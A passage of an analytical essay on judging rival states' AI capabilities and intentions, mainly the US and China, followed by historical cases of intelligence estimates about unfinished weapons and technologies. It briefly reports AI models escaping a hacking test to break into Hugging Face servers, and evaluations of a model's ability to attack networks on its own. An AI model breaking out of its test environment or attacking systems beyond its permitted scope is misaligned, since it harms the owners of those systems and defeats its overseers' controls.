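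User numbers are also a poor measure of military strength. The weekly count for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil does not separate staff who plan operations from staff who edit emails. To know whether AI has made a force more dangerous, an analyst would need to watch that force in exercises with unreliable networks and an opponent trying to fool it.

### The gap, or what the rival can do

Officials disagree about whether to measure how far the rival is behind or what its systems can do regardless of who is ahead.

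The case for tracking the gap is strongest where the two sides' AI systems compete directly. If American defenders have a better model than Chinese attackers, they can find and repair flaws first. The gap also affects how much American labs feel able to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the worry is more psychological than technical, since new reasons to fear China appear however large the measured gap is. That seems partly right, though how large a lead is enough also depends on what China's leaders would do with the most capable AI, and whether they seek AGI at all.

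tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, keep the gap but want to measure a different one. They would ask how large it would be if American labs slowed down. For that, analysts must separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling and espionage. This is more useful to anyone who is thinking about a slowdown, but harder to measure, because it concerns a situation that has never occurred.

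The argument for absolute measurement is that a model can do harm even if it trails the best one. A hospital with old software is not safer because the model that breaks into its network is eight months behind. The UK AISI and CAISI evaluation of Kimi K3 supports both views. The model was poor at hacking compared with American models, but it completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, though they note that the simulation had no active defenders and set off no alarms. Similarly, DeepSeek R1, a January 2025 model that was never at the frontier, scored 38.6% on a virology test on which the human average was 22.6%, according to the CNAS report in Huxiu's translation.

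The ministers in the invented case should start with the absolute question. They fear a model that can black out a city, so their analysts should define that ability and test for it directly. Knowing the gap then helps them estimate when a rival will reach a given level. In July 2026 the best American models could take over their target in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 could do so in none. If Chinese labs stay four to eight months behind in hacking, one of their models should match that American result between about November 2026 and March 2027. A government that tests its own country's best models can therefore get several months' notice of what a rival's will be able to do, as long as the rival is still behind.

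## Judging what a rival intends to do with AI

Tests of AI models cannot show what a rival's leaders will do with them. When the capability is four to seven years away, as in the invented case, those leaders may not have decided how to use it, and other people may be in office by the time it works. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a Chinese analyst who wants to know how Washington would use AGI in 2031 has to judge the intentions of a president who has not been elected yet. Xi Jinping faces no term limit, but he will turn 78 that year.

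Leaders who stay in office also change course. On 26 September 2026, after a summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down AI and should not work with China on it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 20 November, after another meeting, he said that he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since guardrails need not involve sharing technology. But an analyst who wrote in September that Trump opposed any cooperation would have had to revise that judgment within eight weeks, even though neither country's stock of chips could have changed much in that time.

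A new capability can also change what leaders want. A minister who has never thought of switching off a neighbour's power grid may consider it once an agency offers a reliable way to do it.

### Planning on capabilities alone

The military preference for planning around a rival's capabilities rests on four premises. Nobody can reliably know what a rival's leaders will want in several years. Those leaders can change their minds faster than a threatened country can build defences. Being unprepared for an attack may lose a country a war, which is worse than wasting money on defences it never needs. And no world government will protect it. On these premises, a prudent country should prepare for whatever the rival could do. The political scientist John Mearsheimer holds a strong version of this view, in which states must "assume the worst" about one another, as Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) explains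 in *In the Eye of the Beholder*.

A government that consistently judged other states by their capabilities alone would have to treat every technically able state as an enemy. British planners, for example, would have to prepare for a French attack, a possibility they now ignore. No government has the money to prepare against every capable state, and it cannot choose among them by capabilities alone.

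The case for planning on a rival's capabilities alone is weakest where it assumes that too much preparation only wastes money. A preventive attack or a crash programme to build AGI could bring on the conflict that its supporters fear. Repairing a hospital's software risks wasting little more than money, because it protects the hospital against any attacker and threatens nobody. A government can repair its power grid on the basis of capabilities alone, but it needs a judgement about intentions before it does anything that the rival could reasonably see as hostile.

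### Two ways to misread a rival

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, used psychology to explain why such judgements go wrong. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that governments tend to see a rival as more unified than it is. Officials know about the quarrels, muddles and accidents on their own side, but they see only the results of the rival's and mistake those results for a plan.

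The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, says that Washington often mistakenly perceives Chinese AI as a "state-directed monolith". Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, while MiniMax earns about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to win cloud customers, and DeepSeek publishes its own to attract researchers. These strategies are good evidence that the companies compete, but weaker evidence that a company could refuse an order from Beijing, since a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

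Another common error is mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that a rival sees the world as they would in its place. In the American failure over Iraq's weapons, which Jervis later studied, analysts took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he had something to hide. They gave too little weight to his other motives, such as keeping Iran afraid of him.

*China's AI Strategy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, contains a possible case of mirror-imaging. At a Washington event, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not destabilised relations with China more. He said that if he were Xi, hearing what American labs say about transforming the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Krejsa was trying to see the matter from Beijing's side, but he reasoned from the American labs' beliefs. The article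 argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy soon than about AGI. If Xi doubts that AGI is near, or that it would be decisive, he has less reason to find the lead intolerable.

### What makes a signal informative

A hostile leader can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one, so a promise does little to distinguish them. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. They give more weight to costly signals, which Yarhi-Milo defines as actions that use up substantial resources a state cannot recover, or that severely limit what it can do later. Examples include invading a neighbour, which signals hostility, and signing an arms treaty with effective inspections, which signals restraint.

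Even an action that requires a large sacrifice is evidence of a state's intentions only if it is worthwhile for a peaceful state and not for an aggressive one. Suppose that each kind of state would gain 10 units if others trusted it. By opening every large data centre to foreign inspectors, the peaceful state would lose 4 units, mostly in commercial secrets. The aggressive state would lose 15, because it would also have to give up a hidden weapons programme. Accepting inspections would therefore leave the peaceful state with a net gain of 6 and the aggressive one with a net loss of 5, so acceptance is good evidence of peaceful plans. If the aggressive state could move its programme somewhere the inspectors never go, its loss might fall to 5. Both states would then accept, and observers would learn nothing about either state's plans from its acceptance.

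By this test, a huge data centre is poor evidence of what its owner wants, even if it costs tens of billions of dollars, because a country would build one whether it wanted better chatbots or wanted to dominate its neighbours. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that a military build-up can convince others that a state wants to expand for reasons other than security. That inference is harder to draw from an AI build-up. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security points out that chips, data centres and skilled staff all have civilian uses and do not by themselves prove that a secret programme exists.

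### What leaders and their agencies notice

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of which evidence governments use in practice to judge a rival's intentions. One is that they look at changes in the rival's armed forces. Another is that they look at other costly actions, such as treaties and foreign interventions. Her own, which she calls selective attention, is that leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different evidence. Leaders respond to vivid information, above all their impressions from personal meetings, and interpret it through their existing beliefs. Agencies rely on what they know best, usually the rival's weapons.

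She tested these explanations on three cases: American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, American views of it during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews. In each case she checked whether opinions changed when an explanation predicted they would, and then whether officials gave the reasons it predicted. With an arms treaty, for example, governments that judge by armed forces should change their minds when the rival's forces shrink, while those that judge by other costly actions should do so when the rival signs.

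The abstract of *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations. People with the same information can disagree, as they did in the Carter administration. When the Soviet Union intervened directly in Ethiopia in 1978, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski took it as a sign of wider expansion, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance drew much milder conclusions.

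Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, so her study does not show whether leaders should trust their impressions. Neville Chamberlain wrongly believed after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that Hitler would keep his word, while Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him, correctly, that Soviet policy was changing. All three of her cases concern democracies judging dictatorships, because the dictatorships' archives were too thin to study the reverse. Any claim that Chinese leaders and agencies differ in the same way would be a guess.

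For AI, her result suggests that a president judging China's intentions may give more weight to a dinner with Xi than to any estimate of Huawei's output. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his new name for AI, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Intelligence agencies will tend instead to count chips and compare test scores, because they can measure these.

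### Is China seeking AGI?

American companies and officials often describe a race to AGI. OpenAI has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. In July 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, did publish a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. But a country could lead the world in factory robots, medical software and surveillance without trying to build AGI.

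Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. Beijing and several provinces have run AGI initiatives since 2020, and the article argues that the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 wrote AGI-linked targets into national policy. On this reading, Chinese leaders see advanced research and widespread use as supporting each other. The local initiatives are good evidence that AGI is an accepted aim of Chinese policy. The AI+ plan is weaker evidence, because its best-known targets are for the uptake of AI agents and smart devices, set at 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

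China could also be seeking AGI by a route that American analysts watch less closely. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese support for AI in robots, drones and other machines that learn from the physical world. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions this approach. Many of its Chinese supporters doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, according to the journal *American Affairs*. If they are right, chip counts and chatbot scores are a poor measure of China's progress. But robots are also useful in factories, so even a government with no interest in AGI would have reason to pay for them.

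Companies and the state may want different things. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April 2026 that firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, while policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on cheaper models, wider use and physical machines. According to *American Affairs*, the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

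Other writers doubt that there is a race. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) finds no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. It interprets an April 2025 law promising private firms stronger protection as a loosening of state control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hannas works, replies that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but has not played down AGI. The absence of a visible crash programme is still meaningful, because such a programme would need to concentrate scarce chips in a few places, and as far as outsiders can tell, China has spread its chips across many companies and sites.

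In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes interprets Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the truth may be a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley and may never do so. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, he also does not regard AGI as a formally defined national goal. The Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards AGI, which is a much weaker commitment than a target with a date.

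Stokes's conclusion fits the public evidence better than a simple yes or no, but it is hard to prove wrong, since almost any Chinese action is consistent with a mixture. A bigger problem is that a shortage of chips can look like a lack of interest. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies could not match that even if Beijing asked them to, and Chan attributes China's different priorities partly to limited compute and capital. If the shortage eased, the allocation of new chips would be a better test of intentions, and analysts could choose it as an indicator now. A government set on AGI would probably send most of the new chips to one or two leading labs, while one that cared mainly about using AI would spread them among cloud providers, factories and local governments.

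### What an official text can prove

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

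*Qiushi*'s editors are careful about what they publish on such subjects, so the essay is good evidence that the Party now allows this worry to appear in its own journal. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, which makes a slip unlikely. Chinese officials who share the concern can now cite the essay. The essay is much weaker evidence of what Xi believes, and it is no evidence of what the armed forces plan to do with AI.

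The rest of the essay would suit a government whether or not it meant to race. Qing Yuan never mentions AGI or calls for slower development, but asks for room for industry to experiment and condemns export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. Qing Yuan would begin cooperation with subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there. None of this requires Beijing to give anything up. Some Chinese companies are moving towards AI that helps to improve itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

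Other official statements point the same way as the essay. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects several, including a warning that AI could become a runaway wild horse. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI and was looking for encouraging examples, so its collection can't show how typical these statements are. Practical steps would be more informative than statements. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe. If they held back profitable models on safety grounds, that would be evidence that they took the danger seriously, because it would mean giving up revenue.

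### How American AI looks from China

Chinese analysts have also looked to private companies for signs of what a rival state can do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based lab DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studied Chinese military writing, found in 2017 that the match had captured the PLA's attention and prompted high-level seminars on AI in war. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the match was a kind of Sputnik moment. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, and two months later the State Council issued its AI plan for 2030.

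Chinese strategists' reaction to AlphaGo shows that they treated a company's publicity event as a measure of American national power. It does not show that they thought Google took orders from Washington. That belief would have been hard to reconcile with events in 2018, when Google's employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The belief has more basis now that Google supplies models for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil.

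A commentary on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, goes further and presents American policy as a continuous strategy for leadership in AGI. It treats the Stargate data-centre project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. But Joe Biden signed that order in his last week as president, and Stargate is a private venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies announced a week later at Trump's White House. Trump revoked Biden's order that July. The commentary presents the acts of several companies and two mutually hostile administrations as one plan, much as Jervis would have predicted.

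Other Chinese writers complain that Washington controls its companies too little. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a hacking test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI escapes control?"), an article on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) blamed American policy for this, arguing that it leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. A Chinese official could distrust American AI for either reason, but the reason affects how Beijing should respond. Beijing should negotiate with Washington if the companies carry out Washington's plans, but Washington's promises are less reliable if it can't control them.

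Trump said before the September summit that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, and said after it that the United States was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. Not every Chinese analyst takes such American talk of dominance as a threat. The scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new name "super intelligence" as a label that does nothing to improve AI's weak effect on productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

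A president whose voters enjoy boasts risks little by making them. Export controls reduce American chip companies' sales, so for Chinese analysts they are better evidence of what Washington wants. But a government that only wanted to keep advanced chips away from the PLA might impose many of the same controls as one that wanted to hold back China's whole economy. Chinese officials probably choose between these explanations based on what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo quotes a 2012 account in which they saw American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth", ten years before Washington's sweeping chip controls of October 2022.

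## How past estimates of unfinished technologies turned out

Governments have been assessing rivals' unfinished technologies since before the Second World War, and enough files are now open for historians to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most cases concern nuclear weapons and missiles. The closest precedent for AI is a Japanese computer project of the 1980s, to which the United States responded with a billion-dollar programme.

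### The German and Soviet bombs

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in December 1938. Within a year the German army had started a uranium project, with Werner Heisenberg among its physicists. In 1940 Germany captured the Norwegian plant that made most of the world's heavy water, a material some reactors need. Allied scientists, many of them refugees who had trained in Germany, feared that their former colleagues had made as much progress as they had, or more. This fear was the main reason for the Manhattan Project.

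Germany was in fact far behind in developing an atomic bomb. Early in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work to civilian researchers, who still had no working reactor when Germany surrendered. The Allies knew what materials and people Germany had, but almost nothing about what it had achieved with them. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, found a better clue in German universities' lecture lists. Most of the leading physicists were teaching their usual courses, which they could hardly have done during a crash programme. By January 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were doing only small-scale research. American leaders wanted firmer proof, which a scientific intelligence mission found that November in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

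The overestimate of Germany's progress was defensible while it lasted, since even a small chance of Hitler getting the bomb first justified a large effort. But the Manhattan Project continued after that danger had passed. As far as historians know, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1948 the CIA's director sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agencies kept both dates in their estimate of 1 July 1949. On 29 August, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, but according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September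 1949*, CIA analysts who had little contact with the scientific side repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the test.

According to a State Department cover note to the July estimate, analysts had definite proof of a large heavy-water programme and calculated that heavy-water reactors alone could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. They had not heard even "low grade rumors" of the very pure graphite that another type of reactor needs, though the note adds that such a reactor could not be ruled out. The Soviets had been running one in the Urals since June 1948. Analysts also had evidence of a finished plant that appeared designed to extract plutonium. The note suggests that they might be misreading this evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

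The note explains that the earliest date was meant to be cautious, so military planners assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The bomb still arrived about ten months before that date. Soviet spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the American design, and the work had started earlier than most Americans believed. In its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, the CIA presumed that work had begun in 1943. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes how two RAND researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, later found some of the evidence for an early start in ordinary Soviet scientific journals.

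Secret sources provided much poorer information. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a report of a "rumored" atomic plant behind an electrified fence, with details from a returned captive. The Soviet Union surprised Washington again in August 1953 by testing a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test.

### The missile gap

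In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. That December, American agencies wrote that the ICBM programme had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash programme, according to a CIA essay (1975). Early in 1960 they projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range.

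In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a paper the State Department reproduced as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). This was still too high, as the Soviet Union had four operational launchers at Plesetsk and a couple of pads at its test range that it could have used in a war. The earlier projection for mid-1961 had been at least 20 times too high.

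The analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge, slow to fuel and easy to hit on the ground, so Moscow built a handful and waited for a better one. The analysts had seen this possibility. Another *National Intelligence Estimate* called its figures for later years "highly tentative", partly because the prospect of a greatly improved missile could change Soviet plans. Politicians who talked about a missile gap in the 1960 presidential campaign left such warnings out.

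Better evidence did the most to correct the error. The CIA essay describes the missile gap as really a gap in information, which agents, intercepted signals and photographs closed in late 1961. But assumptions also mattered. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. In Washington, a small working group concluded in April 1960 that the test range was the only operational ICBM site, 17 months before the agencies sharply cut their estimates.

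The Air Force still dissented in September 1961, and put the number at about 50. One of its reasons, given in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The Air Force was inferring weapons from behaviour, but Khrushchev was bluffing. The Air Force would also operate America's own ICBMs, so it had something to gain from a large Soviet force.

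The CIA's 1968 talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* accepts that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that Soviet successes in 1957 made on the public, politicians and the estimators themselves. The CIA had an obvious motive to say this, but the alarm did begin with Sputnik, whose signal anyone with a radio could hear.

### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

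The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret work on them. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real vaccines and medicines while its scientists prepared plague, anthrax and other diseases for use in war. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

Western agencies suspected part of what the Soviet biological weapons programme was doing. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the American government publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, found that explanation plausible at the time, but later led the research that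 traced the deaths to a leak from a military site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter for vaccines looks much like a fermenter for anthrax, and small tests don't leave the kind of debris that a nuclear explosion does. Mirror-imaging probably also contributed. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little military use, so Americans found it hard to believe that Moscow would risk a treaty for them. Of the military cases here, this one most resembles AI, because the same staff and equipment served civilian and military purposes.

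### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told an international conference that it planned to build a new kind of computer. MITI counted four earlier generations, from vacuum tubes to chips holding very large numbers of components. The fifth would reason from stored knowledge instead of just processing data. The Japanese chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the main target as a prototype with about 1,000 processors working in parallel that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences, or single steps of deduction, per second.

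The early plans also listed tasks the machines would perform, including medical diagnosis, conversation in ordinary language, and translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators. A new institute called ICOT, with staff on loan from Japan's computer companies, began work in 1982.

Many Western computer scientists took Japan's plan as a forecast. In their book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan would create and dominate a "knowledge industry" and that the American response was almost nonexistent. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that when he learned of the plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". In September 1982 Robert Kahn, head of computing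 at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), proposed a large research programme. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), the standard history of what followed, Kahn justified the cost by citing competition with Japan, which he believed planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology.

In January 1983 a White House committee on supercomputers met, failed to agree and sent the intelligence agencies a list of questions, including how likely the Japanese were to succeed. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983) contains this request and a set of charts on the Japanese plans, several with figures attributed to the magazines *Byte* and *Computerworld*. The CIA drafted an answer and said a longer study was coming. The next 26 pages are withheld from the released file, so outsiders can't tell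 whether the CIA's assessment was right.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, published a mostly accurate assessment of the project. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written after he had visited ICOT, he noted that the project had only about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on loan for three years. He expected them to build their parallel machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that they could give computers common sense within ten years, because that would take scientific discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". He had asked who at ICOT was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

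DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was not very alarmed either. According to Roland and Shiman, he came to believe the Japanese project was no major threat to the United States but would be a powerful argument for getting money out of Congress. Kahn wanted to fund promising research broadly and let uses emerge, but Cooper thought Congress would pay only for specific products with dates attached. So the plan DARPA published in October 1983, *Strategic Computing*, tied the research to military problems. Its showpieces were a vehicle that would drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

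The United States spent far more responding to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project than Japan spent on the project itself. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts Japan's total investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, and a consortium of American companies, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), invested about $300 million more. *Project START* lists MCC, Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme as responses to the Japanese challenge. Japan spent least in the project's early years, when the alarm was greatest. MITI's budget for the first three years was about 8 billion yen according to Kahaner, or roughly $11 million a year at the exchange rates of the time. That figure excludes the companies'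 own spending and a separate Japanese project on fast scientific computers.

ICOT built its machines, and they reached about 150 million inferences a second, within its target range. Uchida (1994) reported in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that one theorem prover settled open problems in mathematics. But the official committee that assessed the project found the results too far from what the market needed for companies to sell them within a few years. Shapiro (1992), an outside evaluator who had believed in ICOT's approach, concluded that ICOT had shown the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to become very large.

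Ordinary computers had improved too fast. Uchida reports that by late 1993 ICOT's language ran at 3.7 million inferences a second on a commercial American workstation, while Kahaner's figures imply only about 200,000 for a single board of ICOT's special hardware. The tests may have differed, but the gap is large. The plan also made it hard to change course. Warren argues in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that MITI had put ten years of basic research into a framework designed for industrial development, with stages, milestones and hardware fixed in advance.

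Strategic Computing failed in much the same way. Roland and Shiman found that it never achieved machine intelligence, and that DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Work on computer vision disappointed, while speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. The Navy got two useful planning systems. The historians also repeat a claim that logistics software called DART did enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. By then DARPA had quietly redirected the money to high-performance computing. War on the Rocks later judged that Strategic Computing had overpromised and underdelivered.

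The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. Strategic Computing deserves some of the credit, but Roland and Shiman note that even some of its supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong path before the Americans responded. The program trained researchers and advanced parallel computing, but it did little to prevent a Japanese takeover, which was not going to happen anyway.

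Western observers misjudged the project even though it was not secret. MITI published its plans and invited foreign researchers to take part, and *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993) records that an American panel visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992. Nobody, including the Japanese, knew whether logic programming would lead to machine intelligence. Western readers also misjudged what Japan wanted. Shapiro recalls that one of the project's aims was prestige, to answer the charge that Japan only exploited other people's ideas. The case is therefore a warning against reading too much into China's published targets for AI. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that AI would become a matter of national power, but wrong about the method, the country and the date, all of which a government deciding what to do in 1983 needed to know.

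### Missiles that could reach America

In November 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. Republicans in Congress, who wanted missile defences, accused the agencies of slanting the estimate to suit President Clinton. A review panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, found no political interference. It criticised the analysts for leaving out Alaska and Hawaii and for paying too little attention to other possibilities, but thought the technical case for their main conclusion was even stronger than they had presented it.

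Congress also set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which reported in July 1998. It concluded that North Korea or Iran could develop missiles able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to, and that the U.S. government might not know when they had decided. The commission disagreed with the intelligence agencies partly because the agencies expected a country to test a missile until it was reliable, as the United States had done. The commission argued that a poor country with foreign help might settle for a few unreliable missiles and hardly test them.

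Less than seven weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but the launch seemed to prove the commission right, and the agencies began to report what countries could do as well as what they would probably do. In 1999 Congress made national missile defence official policy. North Korea did not test an ICBM until 4 July 2017, and a test that November was the first to show enough range to reach all of the contiguous United States.

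The 1995 estimate was therefore correct for its full 15 years and would have held for another seven. The commission's warning is harder to judge because it depended on when North Korea decided to build the missile, which outsiders could not see. If Pyongyang had already decided by 1998, the missile took almost four times as long as the five years the commission had thought possible. The commission was right that the agencies should consider foreign help and unfamiliar ways of developing a missile. Its phrase "within five years of a decision" was reasonable for planning but became misleading when politicians heard it as "within five years".

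### Iraq and Iran

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq said that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

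The evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes was old, thin and in places invented. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball had made up the mobile germ laboratories he described to German intelligence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA took to be parts for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists correctly judged that the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets.

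Analysts also remembered that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found Iraq much closer to a bomb than Western agencies had believed, with a method of enriching uranium that the agencies had missed. In 2002 few wanted to underestimate Saddam Hussein again. Analysts treated gaps in the evidence as a sign of successful hiding, which made it almost impossible for Iraq to look innocent. The dissent in the State Department's intelligence bureau, already described, shows that someone with the same information could reach a better answer on the nuclear question.

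Five years later, in November 2007, the agencies surprised almost everyone by judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 they had said, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. They changed their minds because of new intelligence and more careful checking of sources after Iraq. The UN's nuclear inspectors broadly supported the new judgement in December 2015. They found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had carried on some of the work afterwards, but found no credible sign of any after 2009.

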